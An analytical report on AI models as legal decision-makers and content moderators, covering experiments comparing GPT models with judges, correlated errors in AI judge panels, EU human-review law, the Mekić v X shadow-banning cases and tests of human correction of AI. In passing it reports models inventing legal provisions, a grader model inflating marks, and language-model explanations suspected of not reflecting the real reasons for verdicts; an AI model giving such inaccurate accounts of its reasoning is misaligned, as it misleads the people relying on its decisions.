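The model and the students responded to the earlier ruling and mostly ignored the defendant's character. The judges did not follow the earlier ruling at all, but they upheld 93% of the unrepentant man's convictions and 56% of the remorseful man's.

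The evidence that sympathy swayed the judges is weaker than it sounds, because nearly all of it comes from the first row. The published rates imply that this group had only about ten judges, six of whom reversed. The judges were also twice as likely to uphold the remorseful man's conviction when the earlier ruling favoured him, which neither the law nor sympathy explains. Posner and Saran suggest that the small sample may be the cause.

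GPT-4o also followed the earlier ruling less closely than it seems. It upheld the conviction in 76% of runs even when the ruling supported reversal. The ruling changed how often the model upheld the conviction by 22 percentage points, compared with 32 for the students. Posner and Saran suspect that the model is biased towards affirming whatever the lower court decided. When they instead asked it to assess the trial judgment as a legal scholar, it disagreed with the conviction much more often if the earlier ruling supported reversal.

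The written reasons differed too. GPT-4o mentioned the earlier ruling in 99% of its explanations, while the judges mentioned it in 61% of theirs. No judge mentioned sympathy. Three judges gave reasons that contradicted their own decisions, which GPT-4o never did, but the judges had only an hour.

Posner and Saran then tried to make the model decide more like a judge. They told it that sympathy influences real judges and that it should consider this. The model acknowledged the defendant's reconciliation work but dismissed it. They also told it to follow legal realism, the view that judges do and sometimes should look beyond the formal rules to fairness and consequences. It still upheld the conviction every time and gave policy reasons for doing so.

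Of 14 further tests, most of them on newer models, 12 gave results closer to the students' than to the judges'. The other two were both of GPT-4.1, at different settings. Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, also favoured the sympathetic defendant. Some newer models could read the full documents instead of summaries. GPT-4o's indifference may come partly from the method, because the summaries may have removed the details that made the defendant sympathetic.

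### A car accident and two states' laws

An international war crimes appeal is an unusual case, so in *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) used an ordinary case that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. A driver crashed and badly injured his friend, and a court valued her pain, scarring and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Nebraska law would let her recover all of it, but Kansas law capped the amount at $250,000. The participants had to decide which state's law applied.

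The law that applied depended on which state's court heard the case. Wyoming follows a clear rule and applies the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota follows a looser standard and applies the law of the state with "the most significant relationship" to the case, which Klerman and Spamann took to mean the state where both people lived. They varied the court, the place of the accident and which person was more sympathetic, making eight versions.

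GPT-5 received each version 25 times, with the full documents. Like Klerman and Spamann, Posner and Saran counted any departure from the law as an error.

| Court | Judges who followed the law | GPT-5 runs that followed the law |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (clear rule) | 10 of 13 (77%) | 100 of 100 |
| South Dakota (looser standard) | 22 of 48 (46%) | 100 of 100 |
| Both | 32 of 61 (52%) | 200 of 200 |

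Sympathy made no significant difference to either group. The judges' overall score of 52% mostly reflects the South Dakota standard, which 48 of them had to apply. The difference between the two courts was not statistically significant, partly because so few judges had the Wyoming case.

Gemini 3 Pro also followed the law every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 92% of runs, GPT-4o in 90%, o4-mini in 79% and Llama 4 Maverick in 75%. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 did so in only 50%, slightly less often than the judges. GPT-4.1 always chose the state where both people lived, so it was right in every South Dakota run and wrong in every Wyoming run.

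The 200 runs all used GPT-5 on the same case, so they show that it is consistent on that case but give little evidence of how it would do on others. The judges had 50 minutes and worked without clerks or colleagues, so they may do better in real cases.

### Mistakes or mercy

The definition of an error matters most in South Dakota, where the judges made 26 of their 29 departures. Posner and Saran doubt that the standard there has only one right answer. The standard tells courts to consider where the injury and the conduct occurred, where the parties lived and where their relationship was centred. One judge noted that the plaintiff's medical treatment, the car rental and the defendant's inherited property were all in Kansas, and called the argument based on the parties' shared home state "trivial". Another lawyer might disagree with that ruling, but the judge applied the standard.

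Many other departures were plain mistakes. In 14 of the 26, the judge wrote that the two people lived in different states because the defendant had moved after the accident, but the standard depends on where they lived when it happened. GPT-4o made the same mistake in 12 of its 21 wrong runs.

A third group of judges may have wanted to help the injured woman. Only 31% of the judges chose Kansas law, which has the cap, although the law required that choice in 46% of their cases. Two judges who had Wyoming's clear rule avoided the cap by invoking a public policy exception. Courts in 14 states have struck down similar caps, so objecting to the cap would not be unusual. The numbers are too small to prove that judges were avoiding it.

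Posner and Saran argue that this willingness to depart from a rule can be a strength, because it prevents unjust results and keeps the public's confidence in the law. They also note that GPT-4o decided the war crimes case like a student, and conclude that it must be a worse judge unless students are better judges than professionals. This second argument is weak because students may well be better at the narrow task of following a ruling they have just read, and still be worse at managing a trial or judging a witness.

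The first argument applies to content moderation. Suppose a site bans all nudity, and a reviewer leaves up a photograph of a mastectomy scar posted by a cancer patient. The reviewer has broken the rule and probably made the right decision. Software that follows the rule perfectly will remove every such photograph, and nobody will see the exceptions that might have led the company to change the rule.

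But the same freedom lets a reviewer spare a popular account and punish an unpopular one. Leniency is easier to defend when the reviewer writes down the reason. In the war crimes experiment, none of the judges admitted to being influenced by the defendant's character, so a losing party could not have challenged that influence on appeal.

### A judge's exam in Poland

Both experiments asked for a choice between two outcomes and a short explanation. Writing a full judgment was much harder for the models of 2025. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, tested three models on that year's exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates have 120 minutes to draft a judgment from the facts of a case. The pass mark is 50 out of 100.

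The official examiners scored GPT-4.1 at 37, Claude 4 Sonnet at 30 and Bielik, a small Polish model, at 8. The models could search statutes and earlier rulings, while human candidates relied on their own knowledge, but all three models scored zero for their use of legal provisions. Claude cited articles that don't exist, and GPT-4.1 "invented a problem not present in the case". The examiners worried that GPT-4.1's text looked like a genuine ruling at first glance and could mislead an inexperienced lawyer.

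The same models were good at routine checks. On 101 manually verified cases, GPT-4.1 averaged 98.6% accuracy on yes-or-no questions, such as whether the other bidders had been told of the appeal. A platform does similar work when it checks whether a notice is complete.

Karp and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to mark the three judgments, using the official criteria and a correct legal analysis. It passed all three, with marks of 88, 90 and 85, and gave each 28 out of 30 for the legal provisions. It barely distinguished the best from the worst. A platform that used one model to audit another's reasons could be falsely reassured in the same way.

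The exam scores are probably out of date, and newer models might score far above 37. GPT-4.1 did best of the three, but it followed the law only half the time in the car accident case, where GPT-5 made no errors. The exam still shows that a model can do well on rules and formalities while failing at the reasoning a judgment requires.

### Clear rules and disputed speech

Software has its clearest advantage where the law sets a single test and the case file contains the relevant facts. Posner and Saran cite a 2018 bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues. New York judges were supposed to consider only whether a defendant would flee. A statistical model that predicted this risk could have reduced jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime, partly because many judges also considered factors the law excluded.

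Models can also use context when they are given it. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) removed a negotiated clause from real contracts and asked readers to infer what it said. Language models were right 88% of the time, experienced lawyers 59%, and people without legal training about half the time, while guessing would have been right about a quarter of the time. The models were nearly perfect when the missing term was commercially normal. When the parties had chosen something unusual, the models were right only about 60% of the time, which was still better than any human group.

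Disputed speech cases are harder because much of the context is outside the document. Whether a post is a threat may depend on what happened between two people last year, and whether it is satire may depend on the author's other posts. Lawyers also disagree about which posts are illegal, so there is often no agreed answer to score a model against.

The results on illegal speech support this distinction. GPT-5.5 is newer than GPT-5, which made no errors on the car accident case, but it still made many mistakes with German defamation law. Models may also be less consistent on other legal questions than GPT-5 was on that case. Posner and Saran cite a 2025 study by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which some models gave unstable answers to as many as half of the legal questions, even with the randomness setting at zero.

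The removal-request task closest to the car accident case is applying a precise rule to undisputed facts, such as deciding whether a notice names the item or whether a seller has listed a banned product.

### Why several models are not a panel of judges

Courts often use panels so that one judge's mistake does not decide the case. A platform could similarly ask several models and remove a post only if most of them agree. This works well if the models make different mistakes.

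Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested whether AI models tend to make the same mistakes. They asked models to pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs of AI-written answers and compared the choices with trusted labels. The correlation between two models' errors is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always make mistakes on the same pairs. It averaged 0.42 between leading models from different companies, about the same as between three Gemini models from Google. Among GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, it averaged 0.56.

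To express what this does to a panel, Hossain and colleagues use a standard formula. If *n* models have errors with an average correlation of *r*, they carry about as much evidence as this many independent judges:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Six leading models had an average pairwise correlation of 0.44, so together they were equivalent to about 1.9 independent judges (6 / (1 + 5 × 0.44)). A seventh similar model would add almost nothing.

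GPT, Claude and Grok made many of the same mistakes, so a majority vote among them added little or no accuracy. Each was right about 92% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time, but it was right only 93.3% of the time. On 300 pairs from a dataset about safety, the three averaged 71%. Independent judges with that accuracy would reach about 80% by majority vote, but these three reached 68%, below their own average.

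Suppose three models each judge 1,000 posts and get 100 wrong. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong on only one post, and about one unanimous verdict in 730 will be a mistake. But suppose 60 of the 100 are posts that all the models misread, such as those in which a community uses a reclaimed slur about itself. The correlation between the models' errors is then about 0.57, close to the measured figure for GPT, Claude and Grok. All three will be wrong on at least 60 posts, and about one unanimous verdict in 15 will be a mistake. A platform that treated unanimous verdicts as almost certainly correct would remove most of those posts without asking a person.

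Adding weaker models to a panel of AI judges makes their judgments more independent, but doesn't always make the panel more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five smaller open models to the six leading ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But its majority was right 91.5% of the time, below the 93.3% that GPT, Claude and Grok reached without the smaller models. A platform would have to test each combination of models on cases with known answers.

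The study measured choices between AI-written answers, so the correlation on legal questions could be higher or lower. Human judges also share training and many assumptions. Over half of the judges' departures in South Dakota came from the same misreading of where the defendant lived, which suggests that their errors are not independent either. A fair comparison would measure a human panel's errors in the same way as the AI's.

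### Judges who already use AI

The comparison between judges and AI is also becoming less clear-cut because many judges use AI themselves. In late 2025, Jaitley and Linna surveyed a random sample of US federal judges for *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026). Of the 502 judges they asked, 112 replied, according to LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026). More than 60% of those who replied had used generative AI in their judicial work.

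Regular use was much less common. Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026) puts weekly or daily use at 22.4% and reports that over a third of the judges had never used any of the surveyed tools for work. The most common purpose was legal research. Outside work, 38% used AI daily or weekly, and those judges were more likely to use it in their work.

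The 60% figure is based on 112 replies, so its margin of error is about nine points either way, even if the judges who answered were typical. They may not be, since nearly four in five did not reply, and those with strong views or some experience of AI may have been more likely to answer.

Courts have not settled on rules for judges' use of AI. ABA Journal's *AI use by federal judges is broad but infrequent, new study shows* reports that one in three judges permits AI in chambers, 20% formally prohibit it, 17.6% discourage it and 24.1% have no official policy. More than 45% said their court administration had offered no training. The judges were evenly divided between optimism and concern about AI in the courts.

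People whose cases these judges decide will often not know that AI was involved. In Brazil, only 5.5% of judges systematically disclose when they use it, according to National Council of Justice figures reported in *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (Motta, 2026). The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's public *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* covers how judges in England use AI and the safeguards on that use, but it is general, so parties can't learn from it whether AI played a part in their own case.

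An appeal against a removal decision is valuable mainly as a second, separate opinion. Suppose a platform removes a review because its model misinterprets an exception to defamation law, and the reviewer sues. If the judge researches the exception with a similar model, the judge may get the same misinterpretation. The reviewer could point out this risk only if the judge disclosed using the model.

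## What human review adds, and when the law requires it

A judge who checks a model's answer, or a moderator who checks a platform's software, adds a second opinion only if they are able and willing to disagree with it. EU law requires a person at certain points in the process, and researchers have begun to test how often that person corrects the software's decisions.

### Where EU law requires a person

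The DSA lets software make the first decision alone. A platform may use it to search for illegal content, judge notices and enforce its own rules, as long as the platform discloses this. *Platforms on the hook?* (Vargas Penagos, 2025) compares the Act with related EU laws and finds that it requires human involvement in moderation decisions only once a user complains.

Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and forbids them to rely on software alone. Lawyers disagree about whether a person must look at each complaint. Griffin and Stallman think this isn't required, in *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024). They point to recital 58, which requires human review of complaint-handling systems but doesn't mention individual complaints. On their reading, experts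 could supervise the software by studying samples of its decisions.

The article's wording makes this reading difficult, because the article applies to decisions, and a recital can help interpret an article but can't override it. If software rejects a complaint and no person reviews it, the platform has apparently decided that complaint by automated means alone, even if an expert examines a sample every month. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

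Griffin and Stallman also make a practical argument, quoting the legal scholar Evelyn Douek, that reviewing even the appealed decisions would take an "impractically large workforce". In the EU, however, such a review seems practical. At five minutes each, reviewing the 45.3 million complaints from the second half of 2025 would take about 3,900 full-time people, fewer than Meta alone employs as moderators for the EU. Many complaints need more time, but that many people could at least read each one.

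Other EU laws add duties for particular kinds of content or contact.

| Rule | When it applies | What the platform must provide |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 20(6) | A user complains about a moderation decision | Supervision by qualified staff; no decision by software alone |
| DSA, Article 12 | A user wants to contact the service | A means of contact that doesn't rely only on automated tools |
| Copyright Directive, Article 17(9) | A user complains that the platform blocked or removed an upload | Human review of the decision |
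| Terrorist Content Online Regulation, Article 5(3) | A platform uses technical tools against terrorist content | Human oversight and verification |

*Due diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the Act, contains the wording of Article 12. The European Media Freedom Act goes further for news organisations, though it doesn't mention human reviewers. A very large platform must give a declared media service its reasons before suspending the account or restricting its content, and normally allow 24 hours for a reply. Someone then has to consider the reply, ideally someone who knows something about journalism.

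### Decisions that software takes alone

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies alongside the DSA, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Vargas Penagos argues that moderation decisions qualify, because a post is personal data and a removal enforces the contract between user and platform. The argument is convincing for a deleted account, but a court might consider a hidden comment too trivial to qualify. Article 22 protects only individuals, so a company such as The Dog Book could not rely on it.

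The leading ruling on Article 22 concerns SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. In December 2023 the CJEU held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if a bank drew strongly on it when deciding whether to lend. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so it applies even if the person affected does not invoke it.

The ruling matters to any platform whose moderators approve what the software suggests. If they almost always follow its score, the score may count as the decision even though a moderator approves it. This extends the ruling somewhat, since SCHUFA and the bank were separate companies, while a platform's moderators work within one system. The reasoning still seems to apply, because the Court was concerned with how much the score determined the outcome.

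Without an exception to Article 22, every automatic suspension could break the GDPR. One exception covers decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Vargas Penagos thinks the DSA provides this authority and that its transparency and complaint rules are the safeguards. The argument works less well for micro and small companies, which the DSA exempts from the complaint rules. A small review site whose software deletes the patient's accusation against the dentist in Lyon might instead have to show that automation is necessary for its contract with users. Under that exception, the patient can demand that a person review the decision.

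The rules are stricter for decisions based on sensitive data, such as political opinions, religion or health. For these, the platform needs the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Software that moderates political posts constantly handles such data, and it is debatable whether the DSA alone is a sufficient legal basis.

### Mekić v X

In October 2023 Danny Mekić, a Dutch doctoral student with a paid account on X, criticised the European Commission in a post. X then hid his account from search suggestions, a practice known as shadow banning. He learned of it from other people.

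Mekić brought two cases before the Amsterdam District Court and won both in July 2024. In one, according to *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA* (Golunova, 2024), the court held that X had broken the DSA by failing to explain the restriction or name a contact point for users. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA’s first shadow banning case*, believes this was the first award of damages under the Act.

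In the other case, which concerned the GDPR, Mekić appeared without a lawyer before the Amsterdam district court (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2024). The court ordered X to explain how its software had reached the decision. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, X had to disclose the factors involved, any "reputation scores" and the entries in Guano, its internal log of actions taken on an account. X had a month to comply, with a penalty of €4,000 for each day after that. The order relied partly on Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to learn the logic behind decisions covered by Article 22. The court must therefore have accepted that hiding an account can be such a decision.

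X released the log entries with large parts blacked out and appealed, citing trade secrets. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the full entries and went through X's objections one by one. According to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026), X needed to show a concrete risk for each item and mostly failed. It could withhold employees' names and the exact times of automated actions, since bots could use the times to learn how quickly its systems react.

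The appeal ruling came on 14 April 2026, two and a half years after the post. Members of the Dutch parliament noted that the national regulator had meanwhile refused to act, partly because Mekić was already suing. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak*, state secretary for justice van Bruggen (2026) replied that the ruling applied existing law to one case without reinterpreting that law. Other users can cite the ruling, but X may still contest what it owes each of them.

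BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices* reports that a court in Ghent ruled against Meta on similar grounds, finding that the company had failed to disclose the existence of automated decision-making, the logic behind it and its likely consequences.

### Courts and dispute bodies under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act separately requires human oversight, but only for uses the Act classifies as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, ignore or reverse their output, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for courts and other listed uses.

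The high-risk list includes AI that helps a judicial authority to research facts and law or to apply the law to a case, and AI used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution. A language model that a court used to assess whether a post was defamatory would be high-risk, but a program that only anonymised the judgment would not.

Platform moderation isn't on the list. Vargas Penagos notes that the European Parliament tried to add social media recommendation systems but dropped the idea in negotiations, and that the Commission can still extend the list. A platform's internal complaint system probably falls outside the entry on dispute resolution too, since EU consumer law treats a company's own complaint procedure as separate from dispute resolution.

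It is less clear whether the AI Act entry covers dispute bodies under the DSA. A recital limits the entry to proceedings whose outcome has legal effects for the parties, and these bodies can't issue binding decisions. But a decision for the user obliges the platform to pay the fees, which is arguably a legal effect. No court appears to have ruled on this. If the bodies fall outside the class, the platform's own complaint procedure would have a clearer human review requirement than the independent body that checks it, because Article 21 of the DSA doesn't expressly require a person to decide the body's cases either.

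### How often people correct the software

These duties improve decisions only if people notice the software's mistakes. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested whether they do with 450 members of the public in Germany, who acted as users reporting illegal posts. The experiment therefore covers the people who send notices, not the moderators who judge them.

Each participant saw a feed of 12 posts, ten harmless and two illegal under German criminal law. The illegal posts involved banned symbols, drug sales, or incitement to crime or hatred. To report a post, participants filled in a form modelled on Facebook's, where they had to choose the offence, explain their choice and recommend what the platform should do.

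The researchers divided participants into three groups of 150. One group had no AI help. Another saw a single offence highlighted by the AI, with a short justification. The third saw arguments for and against several offences, with none selected in advance. In the two AI groups, the AI was right about one illegal post and, by design, wrong about the other.

| | One recommendation | Arguments for and against |
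|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI was wrong | 46% | 74% |
| Right when the AI was right | 87% | 82% |
| Median decision time when the AI was right | 3.4 minutes | 3.9 minutes |
| Chose severe action when the AI named too broad an offence | 81.5% | 91.7% |

People who saw arguments were much better at spotting the AI's mistakes, even though the researchers had assigned the more persuasive arguments to the wrong offence. The difference was largest when the AI's error was plausible, such as naming public incitement to crime (§ 111) in a case of incitement to hatred (§ 130). An irrelevant offence misled few people in either group.

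With the arguments, people took about half a minute longer and were slightly less accurate when the AI was right, though the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. Their written explanations were no better than those of the other two groups, which matters because a notice has to include reasons.

The figures for severe action come from only 102 people, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The researchers treat severe action as a sign of excessive removal, but the posts were illegal, so recommending removal was not necessarily a mistake. The clearer finding is that people can correct the label on an offence without changing what they want the platform to do.

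The main accuracy analysis compares the two AI groups only with each other, so it can't show whether either did better than people working alone. The researchers also excluded some participants for reporting harmless posts, so the experiment is a poor guide to wrongful notices.

The results can still help to estimate when a human check is useful. Suppose software is wrong in a share *e* of cases. Reviewers correct a share *a* of its mistakes, but they also spoil a share *b* of its correct decisions. Review then improves accuracy when *e* × *a* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *b*, which rearranges to

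*e* > *b* / (*a* + *b*)

People shown one recommendation corrected 46% of the software's errors but wrongly overrode about 13% of its correct recommendations, so their review improves accuracy only if the software is wrong more than 22% of the time. For people shown arguments, the threshold is 20%. If the software is right 95% of the time, people who see its recommendation are right only about 85% of the time.

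Trained moderators would presumably overturn fewer correct decisions, which would lower these figures. Review also helps much more when the software is unsure. If the software is wrong in half of such cases, review would raise accuracy from 50% to about 66% when reviewers see a single recommendation, and to 78% when they see arguments for and against. But when the error rate is below about 14%, the single recommendation gives the better overall result.

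### Review on real platforms

Platforms don't appear to publish how often their moderators overrule the software, and the EU's reporting template has no field for such disagreements.

Such a figure would be hard to interpret anyway. If moderators reverse 1% of the software's decisions, the software may be excellent and the moderators careful, or the moderators may be exhausted and approving whatever appears on the screen. A platform can tell which is true by adding cases it knows the software got wrong to the queue and counting how many the moderators catch. The experiment did this with its deliberate errors, and a regulator could require the same test.

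The field evidence that human review prevents errors is indirect. Vargas Penagos, citing the Commission's impact assessment for the DSA, reports that platforms relied more on software during the COVID-19 pandemic because fewer moderators were working, and that wrongful removals and appeals increased. The increase suggests that the missing moderators had been preventing errors, although what people posted also changed in those months.

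An Instagram case shows how human review can help when software misses context. The software removed a Brazilian post about breast cancer symptoms because it showed nipples, although the rules allowed them in health education and the image included the words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese. After the Oversight Board took up the case, Meta improved its detection of such context. Over 30 days in early 2023, the change helped send to human review 2,500 posts that the software would previously have deleted. The Board doesn't report how many the reviewers kept.

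Reviewers also disagree with one another. In May 2023 a Pakistani politician told parliament that public officials, including himself, should be hanged for their part in a political crisis. Meta's software flagged a news video of the speech 45 times. One reviewer found that it broke the rules and another that it didn't, so the result would have depended on who saw it first. Policy experts then decided to leave it up, and the Oversight Board agreed, but few posts get that much review.

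In a 2019 study of Reddit cited by Vargas Penagos, a tool that automatically flags posts made volunteer moderators more efficient but also created work for them, because they had to correct its mistakes and answer users' complaints.

Reliable figures on time per decision are also scarce. Participants in the German experiment took more than three minutes to report a post and had no quota to meet. According to Griffin and Stallman, moderators have demanding quotas and fixed procedures that leave little room for nuance. The mother whom Meta accused of child exploitation lost her appeal in six minutes, but it isn't clear whether a person read it.

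The job also harms many moderators. Griffin and Stallman describe stressful work, low pay and constant monitoring, with much of the work outsourced to countries with weaker protection for workers. Facebook alone had about 15,000 moderators worldwide when they wrote. In 2020 the company agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit over psychological harm to American moderators. The EFF, which is critical of automated moderation, accepts that it can spare people some of this harm. The DSA requires the largest platforms to publish some information about their moderators but does almost nothing about moderators' pay or conditions.

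These conditions probably also affect accuracy, because accepting the software's decision is quicker than challenging it. If a platform wants moderators to challenge wrong decisions, it has to give them enough time and not penalise them for slowing down the queue.

### When to trust a machine's decision

Meta lets software decide most cases and keeps people for the hardest ones. It says that people will continue to make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts. The DSA similarly permits automated first decisions but requires human involvement once somebody complains. This puts scarce reviewers where they are most useful, because a person who appeals can supply facts that neither the software nor a moderator had. Automating the first decision also lets a platform remove a stolen intimate image within minutes.

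But most people never appeal. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 30,000 posts and one author in ten appeals. If reviewers see the software's recommendation and correct 46% of its mistakes, as the German participants did, the platform restores 1,380 posts. Even if they correct 74%, it restores only 2,220. A right of appeal can therefore justify automated removal only if the software is already accurate, or if the platform uses successful appeals to find and correct similar cases.

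York and McSherry want software to help moderators, not replace them, and want people to decide every appeal. Others argue more broadly that a person should make every decision that affects someone's rights. A person can notice that a rule makes no sense in a particular case, as with the photograph of a mastectomy scar, and can be held responsible for the result. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics similarly states that AI can never replace ultimate human responsibility.

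In practice, requiring human review of every decision would become largely a formality. The eight largest social media platforms would need about 55,000 reviewers at five minutes per decision, but only 5,500 at 30 seconds, and pressure to cut costs would push them toward the shorter time. Moderators would officially make every decision but would mostly approve the software's suggestions. Griffin and Stallman doubt that having an underpaid worker on another continent glance at a post serves the user's dignity. They support the requirement for a small class of serious decisions, such as closing an account, where it is more realistic, with exceptions for cases like spam accounts.

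Douek (2022) argues in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* that any system this large will make mistakes, so regulators should examine how a company designs its rules, tests its software and responds to patterns of error, rather than judge each decision separately. A single correction then helps many people, as when Meta took the Colombian cartoon out of its image bank.

This view offers little to someone whose own case went wrong. Showing that 99% of a platform's suspensions were correct does not restore the account of a makeup artist who was wrongly suspended and has no bookings. Random samples can also miss errors that affect small groups. If posts in one dialect make up 0.1% of removals, a random sample of 2,000 removals will contain about two of them, and the audit will probably not detect a problem even if half of all removals in that dialect are wrong. Auditors can take more samples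 from groups at risk, but they first have to know which groups those are, and individual complaints are one of the few ways to find out.

Citron (2008) argues in *Technological Due Process* that people are entitled to an explanation and a chance to contest a decision even if the system is usually right. She was writing about American government agencies, whose software denied people benefits. Programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system, and claimants could not discover this from the notices they received. Citron proposed that systems keep a record of the rules behind each decision, and that officials who hear appeals learn about automation bias and explain in detail why they relied on the computer. Constitutional due process doesn't bind private platforms in the United States, but EU law has adopted much of the idea. In February 2025 the CJEU held that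 the GDPR gives people a real right to an explanation of how an automated decision was made, mainly so that they can challenge it.

A right to an explanation is of little use if the explanation isn't the real reason for the decision. Gui and colleagues suspected this of the explanations that language models gave for their verdicts on Dutch influencers. Citron's proposal for a record deals with part of this problem, because software can log the rule, the score and any human action when the decision is made, before anyone needs to defend it. X already kept such a log on Mekić's account, but he had to go to court twice to read most of it.
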